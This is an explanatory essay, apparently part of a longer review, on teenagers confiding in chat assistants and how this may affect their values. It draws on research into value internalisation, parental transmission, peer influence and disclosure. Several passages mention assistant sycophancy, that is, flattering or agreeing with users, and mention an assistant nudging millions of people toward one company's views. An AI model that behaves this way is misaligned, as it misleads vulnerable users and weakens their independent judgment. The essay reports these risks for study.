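# Teenagers who confide in chat assistants, and how this may shape their values

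## What confiding in an assistant means, and why it may bear on values

Chat assistants are computer programs that converse in ordinary language on almost any subject. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Teenagers use assistants for schoolwork, and some also use them to talk over private matters, such as a quarrel with a friend or a doubt about what their parents believe. Teenagers are still working out what they believe is right and important, so an assistant that takes part in these conversations might have some influence on their values.

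An invented but ordinary exchange shows how. A 15-year-old girl, whose family goes to church every Sunday, is four months from her confirmation. Late one evening she tells the assistant that she no longer thinks anyone hears her when she prays, and asks whether it is wrong to doubt what her whole family believes. The assistant replies within seconds that such doubt is common at her age and does not make her a bad person. It adds that many religious people regard doubt as part of faith, and that others leave their religion and stay close to their families. It then asks what set off the doubt. They talk for twenty minutes, until the assistant suggests that she talk to someone she trusts. She used to take such questions to her grandmother, who never learns about this one.

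That exchange, or a few hundred like it, could affect her values in three ways. The first is through what the assistant says. It told her that doubt does not make her a bad person, which is a moral claim that most people she knows might accept but some congregations would not. Its choice of examples also matters. It mentioned people who leave their religion and stay close to their families, but not the families in which this goes badly.

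An assistant can present the same content with agreement, a question or a verdict, so how it responds is a separate way it could influence a teenager's values. An assistant that always agrees may leave her surer of whatever she brought to it. This tendency is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when candour would serve her better. If the assistant asks what set off her doubt, she has to find reasons and put them into words, whereas if it gives a verdict, she may learn to come back for verdicts. Any such influence would be on her habits of moral thinking, and a list of the assistant's opinions would not reveal it.

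The last way confiding in an assistant may shape her values is displacement, in which time with an assistant, or disclosure to it, replaces time with people or disclosure to them. Whether that happened here depends on what the girl would otherwise have done. If she would have asked nobody, the assistant displaced nothing. If she would have asked her grandmother, the answer might have been worse, flustered and one-sided, but it would have come from someone who has lived by the faith in question, who would remember the conversation at Sunday lunch, and whose good opinion the girl wants. An assistant that gives carefully balanced answers could still displace the grandmother, and a clumsy one might lead the girl to ask her.

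### Confiding, assistants and companion apps

To confide is to tell someone private feelings, worries or doubts in the hope that they will understand or advise. The girl did this, but a classmate who asked the same assistant for three arguments against the existence of God, for an essay, did not. A primary confidant is the one a person usually turns to first with private matters. A single late-night exchange does not make an assistant a primary confidant, though a habit of them might. Surveys can estimate how many teenagers have this habit.

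"Assistant" means a general-purpose chatbot such as the three named above. A companion app, such as Character.AI or Replika, is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or character. The two are easier to tell apart by their design than by how people use them. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, points out that a general chatbot can "become a companion in private", and so focuses on patterns of interaction rather than types of product. The distinction still matters for evidence, because people who seek out a companion app may differ from those who gradually start confiding in a chatbot they use for algebra.

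### Values, attitudes and single answers

A value is a lasting principle that guides a person across situations. The European Social Survey (2023) gives the examples of obedience and honesty, which may matter at school, at work, in sport or in politics, and with strangers as well as family. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, which could be anything from a mosquito to capitalism (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021). *Attitudes and Values*, the source of those examples, adds that values are mainly positive and matter more than attitudes to a person's sense of who they are.

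People differ mostly in how they rank values they share. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist whose theory much of this research follows, describes values as an ordered system of priorities, in which trade-offs between competing values guide what a person does. The girl may value both keeping faith with her family's tradition and thinking for herself. Schwartz arranges ten broad values in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict. Tradition and conformity lie opposite self-direction and stimulation, and her question involves that conflict. He also holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an action or judgment has conflicting implications for values they cherish, which fairly describes her situation that evening.

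Suppose a researcher had asked her, before and after the exchange, whether it is wrong to doubt one's family's religion, and her answer had changed from yes to no. Her values may not have changed. She may only have learned that many believers have doubts, her attitude to doubting may have softened, or she may have changed her mind about what one of her values requires. Hanel and colleagues use the term "instantiations" for the concrete examples through which people understand a value. Among people who all value equality, for example, some think of treating children alike and others of equal pay for women and men. Similarly, the girl may value loyalty to her family as much as before, but now think that loyalty includes telling them the truth.

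A value has changed only if tradition itself now ranks lower for her, and that should show in other places. She might care less about the family's Christmas customs, or be less critical of a cousin who marries outside the church, and this should still be true months later. Schwartz's circle can also be used as a check. If tradition has become less important to her, conformity, which sits next to it, should become somewhat less important too, and the values on the opposite side somewhat more important. A shift on only one question looks more like a changed attitude or a reaction to the wording.

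Evidence about attitudes is still useful because attitudes are connected to values. People use attitudes to express values, and Hanel and colleagues note that the two sides on abortion often appeal to different values, such as freedom or the sanctity of life. People may also appeal to a value afterwards, to justify a view they already held. How readily values change is disputed. Hanel and colleagues report one argument that values are too rooted in a society's circumstances for anyone to change them society-wide, and a reply that this is too pessimistic. Neither argument establishes what happens to a 15-year-old whose priorities are still forming.

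### How an assistant comes by a manner and an outlook

Developers train an assistant in stages rather than writing its replies in advance, and its manner and moral outlook come from that training. First the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection that includes news articles, stories and forum conversations. To do this well it must simulate the sorts of people who appear in such text. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, the assistant a user meets is one of these simulated characters, refined by later training. Anthropic is confident that this is an important part of the explanation, but less confident that it is complete. Next, people judge sample answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to reward the kind of answer people like. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who's in Charge?*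 that such feedback can encourage sycophancy and mostly reflects short-term preferences. Developers also train models on written principles. In Anthropic's method, as Fortune (2026) described it, the model critiques and revises its own responses using a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, to which the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

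The written principles are a poor guide to what any given teenager will read. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the document is partly a target and that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with it. The post also bears directly on the girl's question, because it says that greater intelligence does not tell a model which ethical trade-offs to make, so somebody has to choose. The reassurance she received therefore came partly from what people have written to doubting teenagers, partly from what raters liked to read, and partly from what a company decided a good answer should be. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic has far more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child, and that a commercial incentive might affect which traits Anthropic brings out in Claude.

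### How an assistant differs from other confidants

Teenagers have long written about their religious doubts in diaries, which are private and always available. Because a diary never replies, any judgment in it comes from the writer. An assistant offers much of the same ease, since the teenager does not have to see anyone look disappointed, but it also answers, which adds a second point of view to what the teenager used to think through alone.

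A friend answers too, but may be asleep at half past eleven, busy with an exam or tired of the subject. The friend may also disagree, take offence or tell someone else. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that such friction is useful because an unexpected reaction from another person prompts a teenager to revise her assumptions. Assistants are always available and respond at once, and their makers often tune them towards reassurance and agreement. Unlike a friend, an assistant has no family and no troubles for the girl to listen to in turn, and nothing in its daily life depends on how she treats it.

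Companies can make that absence more or less obvious. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a separate version of ChatGPT for users who give their age as 13 to 17, or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. Under OpenAI's rules, this version should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. These rules cover only intended behaviour, and a teenager may still feel that someone is there.

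An assistant's memory also differs from a friend's. A friend remembers the girl's doubts whether or not either of them wants this. An assistant may start the next conversation with no record of the last, or it may use stored notes about her, because memory is a feature that the company adds and can change.

In manner, an assistant is perhaps closest to a counsellor, who listens patiently, asks questions and tries not to bring in personal convictions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant might follow the model of the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who aimed to restore people's capacity to sense their own values and act on them. But a counsellor works by appointment, is accountable to a profession, and sees a limited number of young people. A school counsellor who leans slightly towards encouraging doubt does so with a few dozen families.

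Reaching millions of teenagers at once used to require broadcasting. Some viewers form a parasocial attachment to a television character, a felt bond with a figure who does not know them. But the character cannot hear from them or answer their questions. An assistant has the reach of television and also replies to each user privately. Its answers vary with the wording of a question and with what it has stored about the user, but they all come from one company's model, with one training history. Askell and colleagues write that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same, and could make people's views more alike.

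### How to read the evidence

Researchers use surveys, records of conversations and experiments to answer different questions. In a survey, they ask people what they do, feel or believe. A good survey can estimate how many teenagers confide in assistants, though some may misremember or not answer truthfully. It is much less useful for working out causes. If teenagers who confide in assistants turned out to care less for tradition, the assistants might have changed them, or teenagers who already doubted tradition might prefer to ask an assistant rather than their family. Surveying the same teenagers repeatedly helps because it shows whether the confiding or the change in values came first, but some other change in their lives could still have caused both.

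Records of real conversations avoid the problem of self-report because researchers can see what people typed and what the assistant replied, though not the rest of those people's lives. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, but for privacy reasons they could examine only single transcripts, and they often had no direct view of users' values or later actions. They therefore mainly rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's value judgments, by which they meant that the user was handing those judgments over to the assistant. These ratings do not measure whether anyone's values changed.

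In an experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to discuss a moral question with an assistant and others not to. This spreads people who already had doubts roughly evenly between the groups, so a later difference probably comes from the conversation. But these experiments are usually artificial. The participants are often adults, the conversation is short and on a subject someone else picked, and the researchers may measure opinions within minutes of the conversation ending.

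Researchers often report the size of a difference between two groups as d, which is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose teenagers rate the importance of tradition on a six-point scale with a standard deviation of 1. If one group averages 3.8 and another 3.6, then d is 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the higher group would score above the lower group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. At a d of 0.8, the figure is about 79 per cent. A small d can matter when it applies to millions of people, and it can hide a large change in a few of them. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies to get a steadier estimate, but it cannot correct flaws in a measure that all of them share, and if they all measured attitudes, its result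 is evidence only about attitudes.

No study found so far has followed teenagers' values over years of using an assistant as a regular or main confidant, so this section relies on evidence about parts of the process, some of it from teenagers and some from adults. Developmental psychology comes first because an account of how adolescents come to hold values, and of what confiding does for them, yields testable predictions. Surveys and conversation records then bear on how often teenagers confide in assistants and what each side says, and studies of attachment bear on whether assistants displace human confidants. Research on earlier media indicates how much mass sources have influenced young people before. Experiments on moral judgment and tests of the values assistants express bear on what an assistant says and how it responds. What an assistant owes to the girl, and to a family like hers,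 depends partly on those results and partly on moral argument about the claims of parents, cultures and adolescents. Any commitments by its makers would have to follow from these.

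## How adolescents come to hold values

In early theories of socialisation, the process by which older members of a group help newcomers take part in it, parents did most of the work by passing on their culture's norms, and researchers judged the result mainly by whether children complied. Smetana, Robinson and Rote (2014), in *Socialization in Adolescence*, report that most researchers have since dropped this view because adolescents weigh what adults tell them and sometimes reject it. Grusec (2019), in *How Values Are Learned*, likewise holds that children construct their values rather than simply receive them. Psychologists call it internalisation when a person comes to hold as their own a value they first met in others. Grusec notes that people who have internalised a value are more likely to act on it when nobody is checking.

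Four accounts explain parts of this process, and one invented example can illustrate all four. A mother has a rule that her son must own up when he does something wrong, even if nobody would find out. When he is 13, he scrapes a neighbour's parked car with his bicycle, and nobody sees.

### From hearing a rule to owning it

Grusec and Goodnow (1994), in *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, divide internalisation into two steps. The child perceives the parent's message, accurately or not, and then accepts or rejects it. A boy could misunderstand the message without meaning to defy it. If his mother gets angry about lies only when other people hear of them, he may conclude that her rule is about the family's reputation and doesn't forbid lying about a scrape on a car that nobody else has seen.

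Teenagers seem to misread their parents' values more often in some families than in others. Knafo and Schwartz (2003), in *Parenting and Adolescents' Accuracy in Perceiving Parental Values*, asked 547 Israelis aged 16 to 18 which values they thought their parents wanted them to hold, and asked the parents what they did want. The teenagers were more accurate when their parents' values agreed with each other and when they saw their parents as warm and responsive. They were less accurate when parents were autocratic or indifferent. These are correlations, so warmth may help teenagers to listen, or parents may find it easier to be warm towards a child who already understands them.

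Even if the boy understands the rule, he may reject it. Grusec and Goodnow list three things that make acceptance more likely: the child thinks the parent has acted appropriately, wants to accept the parent's position, and feels that the value came from within. If the mother takes away his bicycle for a year, he may think the penalty absurd and dismiss the rule along with it. If they get on well, he has a reason to want to see things her way. Some evidence for this again comes from Israel, where Knafo and Schwartz, in *Relational identification with parents, parenting, and parent-child value similarity among adolescents*, found that adolescents who identified more with their parents were more accepting of the values they believed their parents wished for them. And if the mother asks how he would feel about finding a scrape on his own bicycle, he may arrive at the rule himself and forget that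 she led him there. Grusec and Goodnow also allow that parents may want a child to move beyond their own position, so a son who ends up stricter about white lies than his mother may still have learned from her.

The two steps apply to a child who can interpret what a parent means. According to the commentary *Beyond Cognition* (1994), they best fit middle childhood and adolescence. The commentary traces the roots of conscience to an earlier age, in young children's emotional reactions and emerging sense of self. By 13, the boy has probably felt bad about lying for years, regardless of what his mother says about the car.

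Whether a teenager thinks a parent is acting appropriately depends a good deal on the subject. Social domain theory, which Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana developed, sorts rules by what they concern. Moral rules protect other people's welfare and rights, conventional rules cover customs such as table manners, and prudential rules cover health and safety. Personal matters include privacy, one's own body, appearance, and the choice of friends and pastimes. Smetana and colleagues report that, in a large body of research, teenagers and parents agree that parents may regulate morality and convention and, for much of adolescence, safety. Teenagers are far less willing to grant parents authority over personal matters.

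The scrape cost the neighbour money, so the boy will probably concede that his mother has a right to insist on a confession. He may not concede this if she invokes the same rule to find out whom he has been messaging. He can keep that to himself without feeling dishonest, because he thinks she had no business asking. Smetana and colleagues add that the personal domain grows with age, and that families often quarrel over matters that the teenager regards as personal and the parent regards as a question of custom or safety. Churchgoing could easily be one of these. The parents of the 15-year-old who doubted her prayers may see Sunday service as something the family does together, while she sees it as a matter for her own conscience.

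Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, concerns how fully a person accepts a value. Grusec sets out its four kinds of motivation in order, using honesty as her example. With external regulation, a boy owns up because his mother might find out and punish him. With introjected regulation, he owns up to avoid feeling guilty, which is in effect a way of punishing himself. Neither counts as internalisation, even though he confesses in both cases. With identified regulation, he owns up because he thinks honesty is important. With integrated regulation, honesty fits with his other values and he thinks of himself as someone who tells the truth.

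According to the theory, parents help a child along this sequence by supporting autonomy, providing structure, and giving warmth and time. Supporting autonomy means offering choices that suit the child's age, acknowledging the child's feelings and controlling as little as they can. Structure means giving reasons and consistent consequences. The mother might tell her son she knows he is dreading telling the neighbour, explain why the neighbour ought to know, and let him decide whether to knock on the door or write a note. Ahn and Reeve (2021) make a related distinction between parents transmitting values directly, through value-laden words and behaviour, and helping or hindering internalisation indirectly, through how they treat the child. A mother who shouts about honesty may be teaching the right value directly while making her child less likely to internalise it.

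Some evidence on punishment fits this account. *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences*, a meta-analysis by Gershoff, found that corporal punishment was associated with more immediate compliance but less moral internalisation. Hitting the boy might therefore make him confess promptly this time but hide the next scrape better. But the association may also arise because parents are more likely to hit children who were already harder to teach. Smetana and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents' behaviour affected parenting style much more than the reverse.

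The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson thought the main task of adolescence was to form an identity, a settled sense of who one is and what one stands for, and that those who did not manage it suffered role confusion. In his view, young people need a moratorium, a period in which they can try out roles and beliefs before they take on adult commitments. James Marcia developed a way to measure identity formation. In 1966 he interviewed male college students about occupation, religion and politics, and assessed whether each student had explored alternatives and whether the student had made a commitment. The four possible combinations of exploration and commitment are known as identity statuses.

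Marcia assigned statuses for broad areas of life, but the honesty rule can illustrate them. Suppose that at 17 the boy still owns up to things because his family does, and he has never seriously considered anything else. This is foreclosure, which is commitment without exploration. Then a close friend asks him to lie to a teacher, and for some weeks he cannot decide whether loyalty matters more than honesty. He is now in moratorium, exploring without having committed. If he concludes that he will keep a friend's secret but will not lie for him, he has reached achievement, which is commitment after exploration. If he had never cared about the question and had said whatever was easiest, his status would be diffusion. People do not always move through the statuses in a fixed order. Some people whom Marcia had placed in achievement or moratorium later moved into foreclosure, and many people are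 still working on their identity well into adulthood.

Exploration and commitment correspond quite well to Grusec and Goodnow's two steps. Knafo and Schwartz (2004), in *Identity formation and parent-child value congruence in adolescence*, studied 267 adolescents and their parents. Adolescents who had explored perceived their parents' values more accurately, whether or not they had committed, and those who had committed were more accepting of the values they perceived, whether or not they had explored. A teenager who is questioning everything may therefore understand her parents' values better than a sibling who has never argued with them. The study cannot show whether questioning produces this understanding, but it is evidence against treating doubt as a sign that a teenager hasn't understood her parents' values.

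### Where the accounts disagree, and whom they describe

Marcia's scheme and self-determination theory are largely compatible, but they differ on teenagers who have never doubted their values. Marcia's scheme requires exploration for identity achievement, so a 17-year-old who keeps his mother's rule without having considered an alternative is foreclosed, however well he can explain it. In self-determination theory, he may have fully internalised the rule, because internalisation depends on whether he endorses it, and people can endorse what they grew up with. This makes a large difference to how one judges a devout family, because their daughter's doubts are close to a necessary stage on Marcia's view, while in self-determination theory she might have made the faith her own without them.

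Researchers also disagree about parental control. According to Smetana and colleagues, self-determination theorists propose using "control" only for psychological pressure, such as making a child feel guilty or withdrawing affection, and calling clear rules and predictable consequences "structure". These theorists hold that children need autonomy and competence but have no basic need to be regulated. Diana Baumrind, whose research on parenting styles dominated the field, replied with colleagues that parents can be forceful and still support autonomy, as long as they are not arbitrary or domineering. Social domain research complicates both positions, since teenagers tend to resent even ordinary rule-setting when it extends to personal matters. But Smetana and colleagues also cite studies that link too much autonomy over personal issues in early adolescence with more antisocial behaviour and,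 later, more depression, so parents should not necessarily leave all such matters to the child.

Much of this research comes from Western families, as Grusec acknowledges of the work in her own book, and the male students Marcia first interviewed are an especially narrow group. This probably matters most for claims about control. Ruth Chao, a psychologist cited by both Grusec and Smetana and colleagues, argues that Western researchers misread Chinese parents as authoritarian when their strictness expresses *guan*, a notion of training that includes care and concern for the child's future. If the boy's family thought this way, he might take a long punishment as proof that his mother cared what became of him. Some evidence suggests that interpretation makes a difference. In one study that Smetana and colleagues describe, African American teenagers were more likely than European American ones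 to see psychological control as a sign of love, and those who saw it this way fared less badly, though the effects were still negative.

What teenagers consider part of their personal domain also varies. Many North American teenagers regard their career and their choice of whom to date or marry as their own affair, while teenagers from some minority families and other cultures do not. Social domain theorists maintain that everybody has some personal domain and only its size and contents differ. What people value may vary less than how families teach it. Grusec describes surveys by Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi in which benevolence consistently ranked at or near the top and power at the bottom. The surveys covered representative samples from 13 nations, as well as teachers and students from more than 50. She also warns that families within one culture may differ from each other more than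 cultures do.

### How closely teenagers' values match their parents'

If internalisation works roughly as these accounts suggest, teenagers' values should resemble their parents', though imperfectly. The degree of resemblance depends on what researchers compare, because parents' own values can differ from the ones they want for their children. Knafo and Schwartz usually asked parents what they wanted for their children. They also asked teenagers what they thought their parents wanted. This let them distinguish a son who misunderstands his mother's view of honesty from one who understands it and disagrees, which a single similarity score cannot do.

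How closely children's values match their parents' also varies from value to value. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* describes a study of 98 East German families, each with two parents and a student, in which values concerning care for others carried over more strongly than those concerning personal success. Parents valued security, conformity and tradition more than their children did. *The distance between the religious values of parents and those of children* reports that in Israel, children's religious values were closer to their parents' when both parents were Modern Orthodox than when one was secular. The average scores were 4.6 for the first group and 4.2 to 4.3 for the mixed homes, a fairly small gap. This would fit if children understand their parents' values more easily when the parents agree, but religious couples may also choose schools, neighbourhoods and friends that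 reinforce those values.

Similar values in parents and their children do not prove that the parents passed them on. Pete Hatemi, a Penn State professor interviewed for PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, criticizes researchers on political views for treating the correlation as transmission. At least three other things could produce it. One is that parents and children live in the same society, so they would share some values even if they never spoke. Researchers can check for this by comparing real pairs with pairs made up of a teenager and someone else's parent. Omnicuris' *Intergenerational value transmission* summarizes one such study, of 1,055 Chinese parents and children, in which the real pairs were more alike than the random ones.

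That comparison doesn't rule out the family's shared circumstances or genes as explanations. The sociologist Melvin Kohn found that parents with more freedom to direct their own work valued self-direction more, and so did their children, aged 13 to 25. According to *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work*, Kohn thought social position shaped the parents' values, which then shaped the child's. But the children may also have valued self-direction because they expected to do similar jobs. Grusec cites a study in which 7-year-old Israeli twins rated cartoons depicting different values. Genetic differences explained part of the variation in how much the children cared about kindness, conformity and power, but not in their openness to change.

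Teenagers may share their parents' values for different reasons. *Intergenerational Transmission of Values* (2024), a study of 325 Italian mothers and their adolescent children, concluded that similarity means little unless we know whether the young people had their own reasons for accepting or rejecting their parents' values. Two boys might both rank honesty as high as their mothers do, one from conviction and the other from fear, and only the first would be likely to keep valuing it after leaving home.

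Teenagers' values can change in two ways, and either can happen without the other. Teenagers as a group may come to care more or less about a value as they grow up, or individuals may change places, so that the boy who cared most about honesty in his class at 12 is no longer the one who cares most at 16. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* reviews work suggesting that Schwartz's circle is already in place by middle childhood, while the order of priorities continues to develop. A child of 10 seems to sense, as adults do, that tradition conflicts with independence, but may still change which one they put first.

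Children's behaviour may be one cause of such change. Grusec reports a study by Michele Vecchione and colleagues that followed 10- to 12-year-olds for six months. The children's values predicted later changes in their behaviour, and their behaviour predicted later changes in their values somewhat more strongly. Owning up to the neighbour might therefore make the boy value honesty more, because people like their principles to match what they have done. However, six months is short, and these children had barely reached adolescence.

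### How readily other people's views move teenagers

Adolescents also spend less time with their parents as they get older. Smetana and colleagues cite research in which European American children spent 35 per cent of their waking hours with family in fifth grade, at about age 10, and 14 per cent by the last year of school. Poorer African American children in cities spent considerably more time with relatives. Less time with family gives other people's opinions more opportunity to influence adolescents, and several experiments have measured this influence at different ages.

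Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, tested 563 visitors to the Science Museum in London, aged 8 to 59. Participants used a slider from 0 to 10 to rate how risky an everyday act was, such as crossing a road while texting. They then saw a rating that supposedly came from a group of teenagers or of adults, but which the researchers had generated at random, and rated the act again. Every age group moved towards the rating it saw. The average shift was 33 per cent of the gap between the two ratings for children aged 8 to 11, 27 per cent for those aged 12 to 14, 18 per cent for those aged 15 to 18, 12 per cent for people aged 19 to 25 and 7 per cent for older adults. An average 13-year-old who first rated an act 4 and then saw an 8 would move to about 5.1, and an average 40-year-old to about 4.3.

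Only the 12- to 14-year-olds moved significantly more towards teenagers' ratings than towards adults'. This finding is often used to illustrate peer pressure, but it is less secure than the finding that influence declines with age. *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception* (Knoll, Leung and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment with 590 new visitors. Influence again fell between childhood and the mid-teens, but the 12- to 14-year-olds' preference for teenagers' ratings was no longer significant in the direct comparison. Younger participants did follow teenagers more when the teenagers rated an act as riskier than the participants had, perhaps because caution from teenagers surprised them. After correction for the number of comparisons, that result held only for the 8- to 11-year-olds.

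Teenagers can also be a good influence on each other. Ahmed, Foulkes and colleagues (2020), in *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence*, asked 520 pupils aged 11 to 18 how likely they were to do something kind, such as helping a classmate with work, or something unkind, such as making fun of one. The pupils then saw a made-up average of other adolescents' answers and answered again. Influence fell steadily with age for both kinds of act. The younger pupils changed their answers more when the others seemed kinder than them than when the others seemed less kind. They may have wanted to look good, since they only had to move a slider, and people often predict that they will behave better than they do.

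Molleman, Ciranka and van den Bos (2022), in *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, avoided this problem by paying 146 participants in Berlin, aged 10 to 20, according to what they did. One task resembled the honesty example because it involved a rule that nobody enforced. Participants had to wait for a traffic light on a screen to turn green, and waiting cost them about half a euro. When they played alone, 53 per cent waited. The researchers then showed each participant three earlier players who had done the opposite. Of those who had kept the rule, 61 per cent now broke it, and of those who had broken it, 29 per cent now kept it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because participants' own first choices determined which group they were in. In both groups, younger participants switched more often. When participants played alone again only minutes later, 55 per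 cent of those who had switched kept to their new behaviour.

None of these experiments measured values, and in all of them the influence came from people, or from what participants took to be people. Their results still bear on why younger people are easier to sway. Molleman and colleagues suggest that younger adolescents may be less certain of their own values, and so look to others for what is right. But they also asked participants to estimate the number of animals in a picture, then showed them someone else's estimate. Ten-year-olds gave the other person's estimate about as much weight as their own, while 20-year-olds gave it about a quarter as much. That task did not involve values, so uncertainty about values cannot be the whole explanation. Younger adolescents seem to give other people's answers more weight in general, whether the question is how many animals are in a picture or whether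 to obey a rule.

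## What confiding does for teenagers, and what this predicts for assistants

The girl who told an assistant that nobody heard her prayers used to take such questions to her grandmother. At 15, she might have stopped anyway. In *Age and Sex Differences in Perceptions of Networks of Personal Relationships* (1992), Furman and Buhrmester asked 549 American pupils and college students to rate, out of 5, how much support they got from each person close to them. Nine-year-olds rated their parents highest, at 3.9. Twelve-year-olds rated parents and same-sex friends about equally, and 15-year-olds rated friends highest. Ratings for romantic partners rose from 2.8 among the youngest group to 3.5 among the college students, who rated them about as highly as friends and mothers. Ratings for grandparents fell from 3.6 to 2.7.

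That study compared different people at each age, most of them white and from comfortable families. But Spitz, Winkler Metzke and Steinhausen (2020), in *Development of Perceived Familial and Non-familial Support in Adolescence*, followed 857 adolescents in Zurich and found a similar pattern. As they grew up, support from parents and grandparents fell, while support from best friends and partners rose.

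Furman and Buhrmester suggest several reasons why teenagers confide in peers. Puberty raises subjects that are easier to discuss with someone going through the same thing. Teenagers also start to examine themselves, and want the company of others doing the same. The psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan thought they needed a relationship between equals, which a parent can't easily offer. Teenagers also want to talk about their families.

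Parents are still important. Kullberg, Keijsers and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants*, cite a survey of 188,000 Dutch adolescents in which 81 per cent would turn to a parent when in difficulty and 65 per cent to friends, so at least 46 per cent chose both. Many teenagers seem to add confidants without dropping the old ones, and an assistant could be another.

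They also go to different people for different things. *Children's Perceptions of the Personal Relationships in Their Social Networks* (Furman and Buhrmester, 1985) had already reported this among 199 children in the last years before their teens. Furman and Buhrmester's later study measured seven kinds of support: a lasting bond, reassurance of one's worth, affection, companionship, practical help, intimacy, and the chance to look after the other person. An assistant is good at practical help, and it can listen to private matters and reassure. It is weakest at giving teenagers a chance to look after someone, because it doesn't need looking after. Kullberg and colleagues note that teenagers sometimes prefer adults outside the family to close friends for sensitive subjects, because these adults seem neutral and likely to keep a confidence. Teenagers may see an assistant in much the same way.

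### How parents come to know

*Parental Monitoring* (Stattin and Kerr, 2000) found that parents knew about their teenagers' lives mainly because the teenagers told them. The study surveyed 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents, and measured how much the parents asked, what rules they set and what their children told them. The finding held for boys and girls, in both the parents' and the children's answers, and whether or not the child was in trouble. Earlier researchers had usually measured only how much parents knew, and assumed that well-informed parents had been monitoring their children, meaning keeping track of where they went and with whom.

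Other researchers thought this gave parents too little credit. In *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior* (2006), Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues argued that parenting may itself influence how much children disclose. Liu, Chen and Brown pooled 32 studies in *Do Parenting Practices and Child Disclosure Predict Parental Knowledge?* (2019). On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, parents' knowledge correlated at 0.52 with what children disclosed, 0.42 with parental warmth, 0.38 with rules and supervision, and 0.34 with asking questions. Warmth and rules together accounted for almost half the variation in disclosure, so parents may influence much of what their children tell them, though it may also be easier to be warm towards a child who talks. The correlation between disclosure and knowledge was weaker in studies that followed families over time (0.42) than in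 one-off surveys (0.57).

A more awkward problem with applying this research to assistants is that it is mostly about routine disclosure, such as telling a parent where one is going, while confiding in an assistant is self-disclosure, the sharing of private thoughts or feelings. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, point out that later researchers often confused the two, and that only one item in Stattin and Kerr's disclosure measure was about willingness to tell. The girl's mother may know that she is at a friend's house until ten but not that she has stopped praying. Still, if the girl started to volunteer less at home, her parents probably could not make up the loss by asking more, since asking added little in Liu and colleagues' analysis once they accounted for the other factors.

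### Secrecy

Teenagers tell their parents somewhat less as they get older, whether or not they use an assistant. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies that followed young people over time, found that disclosure to parents fell slightly (d = -0.15) and secrecy rose slightly (d = 0.19). Kullberg and colleagues describe both changes as part of becoming independent, because a teenager has to decide which parts of her life are hers to share. American teenagers told Tilton-Weaver and Marshall that they disclosed things when they thought the matter was their parents' business or when they wanted help from them. They held back when telling seemed unnecessary or when they wanted to avoid being controlled.

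Secrecy is also a warning sign, and the same meta-analysis cites research in which it strongly predicted delinquency. That may be because parents can't help with trouble they don't know about, though a teenager who breaks rules also has more to hide. How worrying a secret is probably depends on what it concerns. A girl who keeps her religious doubts to herself for a few months may only be working out what she thinks, but a boy who is being blackmailed with a photograph needs an adult who can act.

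An assistant makes either secret easier to keep, because a teenager who hides something from their parents is no longer entirely alone with it. This relief may do the girl no harm, but unless the assistant presses the boy to tell someone, it could lead him to put that off.

### Dwelling on problems with a friend

Friends can also talk about a problem too much. The psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term "co-rumination" for going over the same trouble repeatedly with someone, guessing at what else might go wrong and dwelling on how bad it feels. In her questionnaire, young people report how they discuss problems with their closest friend. *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents’ Social Networks* (Malamut and Andrews, 2026) reports that research using this questionnaire has often linked co-rumination both to closer friendships and to more anxiety and depression.

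Malamut and Andrews asked 579 Finnish pupils, with an average age of 14, which classmates they discussed problems or feelings with, and how those conversations went. Pupils who named more classmates had slightly fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. Those who dwelt more on problems with the classmates they named had more symptoms, but also felt closer to their friends. The way friends talk therefore seems to matter more than whether they talk, although unhappy pupils may simply have more to dwell on. *More benefits than costs* (2026) supports this last explanation. It followed 510 Dutch adolescents over four rounds of questions and compared each one with themselves at other times. When they dwelt on problems with friends more than usual, their closest friendship was better than usual and they were no more depressed. Dwelling on problems together also did not predict later changes in friendship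 quality or depression.

If co-rumination does cause distress, an assistant could make that distress worse. A teenager could go over the same quarrel with it late into the night without becoming closer to a friend. But developers could also train an assistant to notice when she keeps retelling the story and to ask what she wants to do about it. None of these studies involved an assistant, so they don't show which outcome is more likely.

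### What a friend's reaction teaches

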